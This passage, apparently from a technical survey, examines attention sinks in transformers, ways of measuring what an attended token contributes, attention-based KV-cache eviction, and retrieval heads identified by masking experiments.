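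Gu and colleagues tested the rule in language models by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In their small models, the sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1, the rate was 30%. The two sigmoid versions differ only in that division, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence for the spare-weight account. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid also lowered the rate, from 45% to 2.5%, and the model predicted held-out text almost as well as the softmax version (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07).

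The size of the sink also depends on the training task. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a softmax model with about one million parameters to look up a planted value in a string of filler symbols. When training required a prediction at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When it required only the final answer, the share was 4.9%, and the model found the planted value about as often (33% of the time, against 32%). Accuracy was low in both cases, since returning any of the four values in the string would score 25%. The difference in sink size is still convincing, because all three runs trained to predict at every position had larger sinks than any run trained only on the final answer. This result fits the spare-weight account, since a head only has to place unneeded weight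 at positions where training scores the output.

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token receives so much attention because of the direction of its key vector. The key points roughly the same way as the other tokens' queries, so its dot product with nearly any query is large, even though the key itself is unusually small. They describe such a key as a bias, a constant added to the calculation whatever the input.

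If that is right, a model with a built-in bias should not need the first token. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. After training, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text as well as before. Adding an extra value without a key left the sink on the first token. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value vector, so that attending to it would disturb the output, the sink returned to the first token. A sink evidently requires a target that matches nearly every query and adds little to the output. *Contribution Weights* argues that the first token also cancels part of what other tokens add.

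### Protection against over-mixing

Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that attention sinks are useful because they slow it down.

Their argument starts from how much a change in one token can affect the vector at another position. For a model with L layers, they prove the bound

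‖∂v_j^(L) / ∂v_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ_paths ᾱ^(L) ᾱ^(L−1) … ᾱ^(1)

The left side measures how sensitive the final vector at position j is to the starting vector of token i. C limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. Each path runs from i to j and visits one position per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over heads, with an extra term when the path stays at the same position. When more attention goes to the first token, less is left for paths between other tokens, so the products of the weights along those paths get smaller. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them. Because it is an upper bound, it can show only that sinks lower the limit on how much a change can spread.

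Barbero and colleagues tested whether the start token limits how far changes spread by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through the layers. The change stayed fairly contained when the start token was present, but without it, other positions were affected much more and the attention maps became smoother.

This test is hard to interpret because a model trained with a start token may malfunction without one. Barbero and colleagues trained a model of 120 million parameters with the start token always in first place. Removing the token cut the sink rate from 91% to nearly zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. They also trained a model without a fixed start token, which formed its sink on whatever token came first, with a sink rate of 65%, and reached a loss of 2.70. The Gemma result may therefore be due at least as much to input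 unlike any the model was trained on as to a loss of protection.

The mixing account's predictions about training are better evidence. Longer texts and deeper models involve more mixing, so they should lead to stronger sinks. In small models trained on the same number of tokens, sinks were almost absent when training texts were 128 tokens long and much more common with longer texts, although all the models ended with similar losses. The rise from 46% to 78% across the three Llama 3.1 models also fits, but those models differ in more than depth. Neither result excludes the spare-weight account, since a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens. The two accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing at a position where it has nothing useful to add also mixes less.

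### Removing the sink with a gate

If heads use the first token as a way of doing nothing, then another way of doing nothing should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one, a gate on each head's output:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

Y is the head's usual output, X holds the vectors of the tokens the head is updating, W_θ is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing at that position, whichever tokens it attends to.

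The models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The gate cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the weight fell from 83% to 4%. Scores rose from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 58.8% to 60.8% on the MMLU exam. The gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only about a quarter as much as the gate did.

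It would be natural to credit the better scores to the missing sink. The other versions that Qiu and colleagues trained suggest otherwise.

| Version | Weight on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate for every entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
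| Gate on the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate that ignores the text | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gate that never falls below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The gate shared by all heads left 30.1% of the weight on the first token but achieved 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity. The gate that could never close barely reduced the sink and achieved nearly half of that improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to added flexibility, because a head's value and output matrices amount to a single linear map without a gate. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with the total parameter count held equal, the benefit was small (59.1% to 59.6% on MMLU), though the gated model did much better on texts far longer than those it was trained on.

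The table supports the idea that heads use the sink to do nothing. The sink nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate, the gate's value depended on the token being updated, and the gate could close almost completely. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied how the gate changes the outputs of a gated Qwen model with one billion parameters. When many positions draw on the same token, their outputs share a common pattern. Kim and colleagues scaled every entry of the outputs to the same variance, so that a uniform reduction would not count. After this scaling, the gate preserved 74% of the variance along the directions most aligned with the sink and 94.5% along those least aligned, so it was weakening the sink's influence selectively. They also note that Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses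 this kind of gate.

It is unknown whether such mechanisms still work at a million tokens, despite the title of a study by Rizwan and colleagues. They are interested in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, gated attention and a window of one million tokens, but their experiments used models of about one million parameters and texts of at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered the average weight on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but individual runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference is weak evidence that gating helps. The gates also never learned to close (their average value was 0.686), which makes the experiment a poor test of gating, as Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge. They have planned the million-token measurement but not yet made it. Under thresholds they set in advance, a first-token share below 5% at every length would count as a fix, and one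 above 20% at any length would count as a failure.

Those thresholds need to be interpreted carefully at such lengths. In the ungated model, as the input grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but the ratio of that share to an equal share rose from 30 to 97. At a million tokens, a 5% share would be 50,000 times an equal share. Also, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a form of attention that produces no softmax weights, so the measurement could cover only the other 24.

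### Where the freed weight goes

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the gate moved about 42% of all attention weight off the first token. The drop alone does not show whether this weight went to important content or to neighbouring words or punctuation. Their attention maps show that the gated model's final layer attended more strongly to individual tokens, though these need not be important ones.

When a sink is removed, its attention weight sometimes moves to another sink. *VisiPruner* (2025) gives an example from a model that processes images and text, where some image tokens acted as sinks with a combined weight of 0.053. After those tokens were removed, sinks in the text gained 0.051. Manually shifting attention to relevant content does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), this raised attention to the relevant part of an image by up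 to 2.6 times in one model, but accuracy stayed flat.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where the attention weight outside the sink goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, without any intervention. He took 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded the attention weights for 102,400 token updates. He then sorted the weight by the position and type of the token that received it. His broad definition of a sink covered the start token, the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any other token that took more than 5% of a passage's total weight.

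Sinks received 59.8% of the weight, peaking at 84% in layer 2. Oskin gives the other shares as percentages of the non-sink weight, and the last column below shows them as approximate shares of the total.

| Where the weight went | Share of non-sink weight | Approximate share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content tokens at least 65 back | 18.4% | 7% |
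| Function tokens at least 65 back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% | 2% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, layout and matching quotation marks | 5.8% | 2% |

Distant content tokens thus receive less than a fifth of the weight left after the sinks, and about a fourteenth of all the weight. Distant function tokens receive nearly as much. Whether attention favors content depends on how many tokens of each type the novels contain. If function tokens are more common, as they may well be once punctuation is included, the average content token gets more weight than the average function token.

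The 18.4% also understates the attention that goes to content. Oskin sorted nearby tokens by distance alone, so the 52.5% includes nouns and names from the current sentence, and some of the repeated tokens in the fourth row are content too. His 5% rule may exclude more content, because a content token that drew very heavy attention throughout a passage would count as a sink. The figures come from short passages of fiction, and a task that requires finding a fact in a long document could produce a different distribution.

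Few heads specialised in any one of these targets. Oskin divided the targets into twelve finer categories, and distant content received the most non-sink weight in 490 of the 1,024 heads. But in the median head, the largest category received only 23% of that weight.

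## Counting what an attended token contributes

Oskin's figures for Mistral-7B show where attention weight goes, but a token's effect on a head's output also depends on its value vector. Measures that combine attention weight with the value vector change the ranking of tokens considerably, especially for sinks.

### BERT's separator token

BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in the smaller BERT model on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a 128-token segment would together get 1/64 of it.

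Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op" when its usual function does not apply. One head in layer 8, for example, attends most to the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators collect a summary of each paragraph for other heads to use. Building such a summary should require broad attention over the paragraph, but heads updating a separator put over 90% of their weight on the two separators.

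They also calculated how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, changing that attention would have had very little effect on the loss, so more or less of it would hardly have changed BERT's predictions.

### Multiplying the weight by the length of the value

The reason became clearer when Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked at the vectors that a head actually adds up. Let u_j be the value vector of token j after multiplication by the output matrix W_O. The head's contribution to the residual stream at position i is then

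o_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j

and Kobayashi and colleagues measured each token by the length of its term in this sum:

‖a_ij u_j‖ = a_ij ‖u_j‖

This also explains the small gradients. The derivative of o_i with respect to the weight a_ij is u_j, so when u_j is short, changing the weight has little effect on o_i.

On 992 of the same Wikipedia segments, the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. By the new measure, separators, start markers and punctuation contributed little in most layers, despite their large weights. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies had left out the special tokens and looked at attention between words. Weighting by vector length reduces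 the measured contribution of these tokens, so researchers don't have to decide which ones to exclude.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words similarly contribute less. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06). Function words are among the most common, so BERT reduces their influence largely through the value vectors, which a heat map of the attention weights does not show.

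To test the measure against human word alignments, they trained transformers to translate German into English and used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the largest a_ij ‖u_j‖ gave 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Part of the improvement came from discounting the end-of-sentence marker, another token with heavy attention and a short vector. The gain in the best layer is not large compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the plain weights), though the average error over all layers also fell, from 68.5% to 60.4%. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

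### Adding direction

Two vectors of the same length can reinforce each other or cancel out, and a measure based on length cannot tell the difference. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore measure how far each token's term points in the direction of the output:

c_ij = (o_i · a_ij u_j) / ‖o_i‖²

The terms a_ij u_j add up to o_i, so the contributions add up to 1, like attention weights. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which means that the token pushes against the direction in which the output ends up pointing. The formula splits into three factors:

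c_ij = a_ij × (‖u_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, u_j)

An attended token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to that of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and a word a weight of 0.1, and that their vectors are (0, 0.02) and (1, 0). The weighted vectors are (0, 0.018) and (0.1, 0), so the output is (0.1, 0.018), with a squared length of 0.010324. The sink contributes 0.018² / 0.010324, or about 3%, and the word contributes 97%. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, expressed as shares, would give 15% for the sink and 85% for the word.

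If the sink's vector is instead (−0.02, 0), it has the same length as before but points in the opposite direction to the word's vector. The shares by length are still 15% and 85%, but the output shrinks to (0.082, 0), and the contributions become −22% for the sink and 122% for the word.

The same formula works for a whole layer if o_i is the sum of all its heads' outputs. Contributions then add up to 1 across all heads and tokens, so a token in an influential head can be compared with one in a head that adds little. The first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution measured this way. (The paper's table has identical figures for the three-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) In the one-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63% and 24%.

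Direction also makes the influence of the remaining tokens more concentrated than their attention weights. With the first token excluded, the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 2.61, equivalent to an even split over 13.6 tokens. The absolute values of the contributions had an entropy of 2.27, equivalent to an even split over 9.7 tokens. Weighting attention by vector length alone lowered the entropy only to 2.58.

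### Removing tokens by rank

To test which measure best identifies the tokens a model needs, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each head by their average score over all the positions that could attend to them. They then set the vectors u_j of some tokens to zero in every layer, working upwards so that each change affected the layers above it. They measured comprehensiveness, the damage from removing the highest-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, the damage from removing the lowest-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, the first should be large and the second small.

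The experiment compared four rankings: the attention weight, the weight times the length of u_j, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution. It used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and measured damage as the change in perplexity on GSM8K mathematics problems and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Contribution weights performed best on both tests, and plain attention weights performed worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length added little more, and including direction brought the largest improvement. The pattern was similar on MMLU and other question-answering benchmarks, where Llama-3.1-8B kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to choose what to remove. The advantage was less uniform when a single removal threshold applied to the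 whole network instead of one per layer.

This test favors contribution weights because it deletes terms from a sum, and a contribution is defined as a term's share of that sum. The better ranking was still not guaranteed, because perplexity depends on everything the later layers do with the result.

A larger problem is that the main tests never deleted the sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected every token whose vector was almost parallel to the start marker's (a cosine above 0.95), reasoning that such tokens have no meaning and that deleting them does disproportionate damage. In an appendix, they allowed the sinks to be deleted. Deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights then made the models collapse at once, while deleting those with the highest contributions did more gradual damage.

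Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the collapse as a sign that attention wrongly ranks structural tokens as important. But under their definition of comprehensiveness, greater damage means a better ranking, so attention would score best on this version of the test. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them near the bottom, yet removing those tokens hurt the model early. The measure works well for comparing tokens that carry content, but a small contribution to a layer's output does not mean the model could produce its answer without the token.

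### How much the attention weight reveals by itself

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how closely the weights shown in a heat map follow the contributions, using regressions on five million sampled values from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of the variance in contribution that each factor, or product of factors, explains on FineWeb-Edu.

| Factors used | Ordinary tokens | First token |
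|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.079 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.157 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.611 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.725 |

All three factors together would explain all of the variance, because their product is the contribution. For ordinary tokens, the attention weight explains more than either other factor alone, but still less than half of the variance. Adding the cosine raises the explained share to 0.834, a much larger gain than adding length. For the first token, the weight explains almost nothing, and the contribution depends mainly on the length and direction of the token's vector. Results on GSM8K were nearly the same, with the attention weight alone explaining 0.455 of the variance for ordinary tokens and 0.085 for the first token.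 A heat map of attention weights is therefore a rough guide to what ordinary tokens contribute and nearly useless for the first token, the attention sink, which usually dominates the map.

### Whether sinks suppress other tokens

Researchers had mostly attributed the sink's small contribution to its short value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the vector's direction matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which averaged about 0.2 with one another.

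They argue that the purpose of this opposition is to suppress output the head doesn't need, so the sink does more than hold spare weight. Even a head that needs nothing from the text picks up small amounts from many tokens. Because the tokens' vectors share a direction, these amounts add up instead of averaging out. A sink that points the other way cancels part of the sum. In the second version of the worked example, it cut the output from 0.1 to 0.082.

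To test this, they shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B without changing the attention weights. Perplexity on 128 web texts rose steadily as the vector approached zero. This shows that the model relies on the vector, but the reason is less certain. The later layers learned to work with that vector present, and removing any constant part of their input could hurt performance, whether or not it was suppressing something.

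The geometric evidence is weaker still. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that a head's output was shortest when the sink had most but not all of the attention, which they attribute to the sink's vector opposing those of the other tokens. But a sink vector at right angles to the others would produce the same kind of pattern. If it has length 0.2 and the mixture of the others has length 1, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.96. When the researchers set the sink's vector to zero, the shortest head outputs moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens. That is almost inevitable, since the output is then a mixture of only ordinary tokens' vectors.

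The small models of Gu and colleagues, however, worked just as well with a sink whose value was exactly zero and so could not oppose anything. Transformers therefore probably don't need suppression by opposition, though Llama-3.1-8B may use it.

Some sinks contribute much more to the output than others. In most of the image-and-text models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, image tokens that acted as sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the output. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction (the cosine between the outputs with and without it was at least 0.98). Gemma-4 was an exception in the layers that can attend only to nearby tokens and so cannot reach the sink in the text. Image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution changed the output's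 direction drastically, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.67. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from "computationally active" ones, and suggests that its detector of false statements relies mainly on the active ones. A sink's effect on the output therefore has to be measured for each model and layer.

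### Deciding which tokens to delete from memory

To save memory, many methods for running language models delete the stored keys and values (the KV cache) of the tokens that seem least important, and several well-known ones use attention to identify those tokens. As *ForesightKV* (2026) describes them, H2O keeps the tokens with the highest attention summed over the text so far, and SnapKV scores each token by the attention it receives from the last few tokens of the input. Newer methods, including *OBCache* (2025), instead estimate how much a deletion would change the output.

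Deleting a token from the cache differs from setting its value vector to zero, because it also raises the other tokens' weights. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact change in a head's output when token j disappears:

Δ_j = a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j)

Here o is the head's output, v_j the token's value and a_j its weight. In the first version of the worked example, deleting the sink raises the word's weight to 1 and moves the output from (0.1, 0.018) to (1, 0). Deleting the word moves the output to (0, 0.02). Deleting the sink thus changes the output nine times as much as deleting the word, even though the sink contributes 3% and the word 97%. A token with almost no content of its own can therefore be the worst one to delete, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-13B.

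The formula also shows that a token can have a large contribution even if deleting it would change nothing. If a token's value equals the head's output, then o − v_j is zero, and deleting the token has no effect because the remaining tokens already average to the same vector. Its contribution still equals its attention weight, which may be large. AnDPro, an earlier deletion method, scores tokens by a_j (o · v_j), the numerator of a contribution weight, and would keep such a token, while DropKV would delete it.

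Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-text skills, using texts of 128,000 tokens and keeping only 5% of the cache. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method and what it scores | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| SnapKV: attention | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV: attention, then attention × value length | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
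| AnDPro: attention × projection on the output | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| DropKV: change in output after deletion | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Accounting for the length of the value vectors made hardly any difference, while estimating the effect of deletion helped considerably. But nearly all of DropKV's lead over SnapKV comes from two of the eleven tests, which both require finding planted information. On one of them, Qwen's score rose from 16.4 to 81.6. On LongBench, which includes question answering, summarisation and programming, the lead was only 1.1 to 1.6 points.

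Zhang and colleagues attribute DropKV's entire lead over SnapKV to its use of the values, but DropKV also squares the attention term before summing it over the last eight input tokens. Squaring favours a token that one of the eight attends to strongly over a token that all eight attend to weakly. That could help with planted facts even if the method ignored the values, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. In a more controlled comparison, *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) found that adding a term for the values to SnapKV's score raised results by 0.45 points on average and improved them in 68.9% of cases. Versions that added the other terms without this one showed no gain.

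Attention weights are better for choosing which tokens to keep than their poor performance as a measure of contribution would suggest. In *Trust the Mass*, Shi and Gu (2026) examined how well any method could choose a fixed number of tokens for one known query. They searched for the best subsets of 4 to 32 tokens in 220,656 sets of attention weights from eight models. Keeping the tokens with the largest weights was close to the best choice, and the best subsets they found reduced the remaining error by a median of only 2 to 5%. The error equals the total weight of the deleted tokens times the distance between the average value of the deleted tokens and that of the kept ones. When the deleted weight is small, little error remains for a better choice to remove.

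Real methods do much worse because they must choose which tokens to keep before they know the later queries. At the cache sizes engineers use, SnapKV's error was about twice that of keeping the tokens with the largest weights for each query. In a retrieval test with Llama-3.1-8B, deleting tokens before the question arrived lowered accuracy by 87.6 points compared with deleting them afterwards. A passage that received little attention while the model read the document can turn out to contain the answer. Shi and Gu caution that their search measured the error in single heads' outputs, which need not match the effect on the next predicted token.

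Garcia (2026) found in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* that attention can also miss tokens that matter throughout. The experiments tested seven deletion methods, including H2O and SnapKV, under the same cache size limit, with tokens deleted while the model wrote its answer. On question answering, all seven methods scored below 0.064 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.315 without deletion. Reserving 10% of the cache for the start of the prompt and 10% for its end restored seven models to 69–90% of their normal scores, with about an eighth of the tokens kept.

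With both ends protected, the choice of method mattered much less. In Phi-3.5, simplified versions of the attention-based methods scored within 0.02 of a rule that deletes the least recently used tokens, and in models with fewer key-value heads they were ahead by at most 0.021. More faithful versions of two other methods, which choose tokens separately for each head, added 0.03 to 0.04. Protection may help so much because H2O and SnapKV would otherwise keep the first token, the attention sink, but delete the tokens that mark off the instructions and the question. In a small measurement on 30 texts, the first token received about 75% of the attention paid to the prompt, while the other tokens near the prompt's ends, such as these markers, received less than half of an even share.

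## Heads that find the text an answer depends on

Attention heads in the same model differ greatly, which figures for the whole model don't show. Sun and colleagues located planted answers best with one well-chosen head and did badly with a head from the last layer. Other experiments have found small groups of heads that attend to the passage containing the answer. When researchers switch those heads off, the models often fail to give the answer. This is the strongest evidence that attention can follow important content.

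### Heads that copy from the text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack task. The experimenter hides a short statement (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a claim about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which was to have a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather. Wu and colleagues checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

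They count a head as copying a token when two conditions hold as the model writes its answer. The token it is writing must occur in the needle, and the head's largest attention weight must fall on that same token inside the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens that head h copies, the head's retrieval score is

score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths and ten insertion points. The score depends on which token has the largest attention weight, not on how large that weight is, so a head with diffuse attention can still score well.

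In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 45 to 73% of heads scored zero. Only 3 to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Further training hardly changed which heads these were, since scores in a base model and its later versions correlated above 0.8. Some heads responded to every needle (12 in one Llama-2 model and 36 in one Yi model), while others copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

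A high score shows that a head attends to the word the model is about to write. The model might still get the word from another head, so Wu and colleagues tested what happened when they masked heads. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle task below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. In one example, a model without its retrieval heads gave a fluent but wrong answer, recommending going to the beach. When only some of these heads were masked, models tended to return part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park.

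The effect also appeared in ordinary documents, but its size depended on the task. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking other heads made no significant difference. On exam questions and mathematics problems, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model gave only an answer, but considerably reduced performance when it reasoned in writing first, probably because the model has to refer back to the question at each step.

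Wu and colleagues also examined errors in unmasked models. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it extracted the wrong sentence, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place. Attention was therefore concentrated in both kinds of error, as well as in correct answers.

### What masking other heads controls for

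Researchers have since repeated the masking test on newer models and found similar results. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) masked 58 retrieval heads in a Qwen2.5 model, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) masked 128 heads in a Qwen model and eight in a Gemma model.

| Model and task | Score with selected heads masked | Score with random heads masked |
|---|---|---|
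| Qwen2.5, finding a needle | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen, retrieving a record | 10.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemma, retrieving a record | 44.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, counting records in a category | 16.5% | 91.3% |
| Gemma, counting records in a category | 17.6% | 53.6% |

Masking random heads tests whether removing any group of heads would do the same damage, but a single random group is a weak control. *HeadMem* (2026) masked many random groups in Llama-3.1-8B and found that some of them also did serious harm, which it traced to one critical head in each group. When that head was left on and the rest of the group was masked, the model scored between 69.0 and 86.1 across the five most harmful groups, compared with 82.5 when intact and 54.4 with the detected retrieval heads masked. A researcher who had used only one of those five groups as a control could have concluded that retrieval heads matter no more than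 other heads.

The opposite mistake is to label a head a retrieval head when the model needs it for everything. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) guards against this and ranks heads without using attention weights. It first removes each head's output and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. It then runs the model on the same text with a different question, inserts the head's output from the original question, and checks whether the original answer becomes more likely. Finally, it keeps only heads whose removal hurts the retrieval task more than it hurts three matched control tasks.

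### Retrieval by meaning

The copying score misses any head that finds a passage without attending to the exact word the model writes next. Suppose a novel says that Anna had not slept since the letter came, and the model writes that worry kept her awake. If a head attended to "slept" as the model wrote "awake", its score would not rise, even though it found the right sentence.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replaced copying with a measure of how much attention the question pays to the relevant passage:

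QRscore_h = (1 / |q|) Σ_{i in q} Σ_{j in d*} a_ij

Here i runs over the tokens of the question q, j runs over the tokens of the passages d* that contain the needed information, and a_ij is head h's attention weight. A score of 0.3 means that the question's tokens give those passages 30% of their attention on average. Computing the score requires marking the relevant passages but not knowing the wording of the answer. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, and called the highest-scoring heads query-focused retrieval heads.

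In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Chance would predict one shared head among the model's 1,024, but the two groups are still largely different. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle task almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the copying heads were selected using the needle task, while the query-focused heads were selected using questions about chat histories.

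Zhang and colleagues then used the heads' attention to search long texts. They ranked passages by the attention each received from 16 heads, minus the attention it received when they replaced the question with "N/A". This removes attention that a passage attracts regardless of the question. The table shows the percentage of relevant material in LongMemEval that this method found with each of four ways of choosing heads.

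| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Part of the improvement comes from more realistic examples and part from the new score. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new score to the old needle task, the Llama figure was 83.4 and the Qwen figure was 79.7. The score therefore accounts for about half of the gain over copying heads in Llama and most of it in Qwen. The choice of heads was fairly stable. Three separate sets of 128 questions produced lists of 64 heads that had 50 to 57 heads in common.

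Finding the right passage did not guarantee a right answer. On CLIPPER, where models check claims about whole books, the five chapters ranked highest by the attention of a Llama model with three billion parameters contained 94.6% of the relevant material, almost as much as the 98.2% for a model with 70 billion. When the models answered from those chapters alone, the large model's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 74.1%, but the small model's fell from 25.2% to 24.4%.

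Attention weights also don't show what a head passes on, a problem that contribution weights address within a layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly the information they take from the needle pushes the model towards the answer. It used NoLiMa, a needle task in which the question and the needle share few words. In most of the models tested, this ranking was better at finding heads whose removal hurt performance than ranking them by attention alone. Removing the top 50 heads brought the score close to zero.

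Removing heads that push towards the answer must make the answer less likely, so this test risks being circular. The paper therefore also removed the lowest-ranked heads. Their effects on the answer's score were also large in absolute size, but performance stayed near normal. In models that process images, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) compared the 100 heads that attended most to the relevant image with the 100 that passed on the most information about it. Fewer than half of the heads that attended most (35 to 47) were also among those that passed on the most information.

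### Training with retrieval heads switched off

If models need their retrieval heads to use long texts, strengthening those heads should help. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a method called RetMask. They identified retrieval heads by the copying score, then had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with those heads masked. They then trained the intact model to prefer the answers given without masking.

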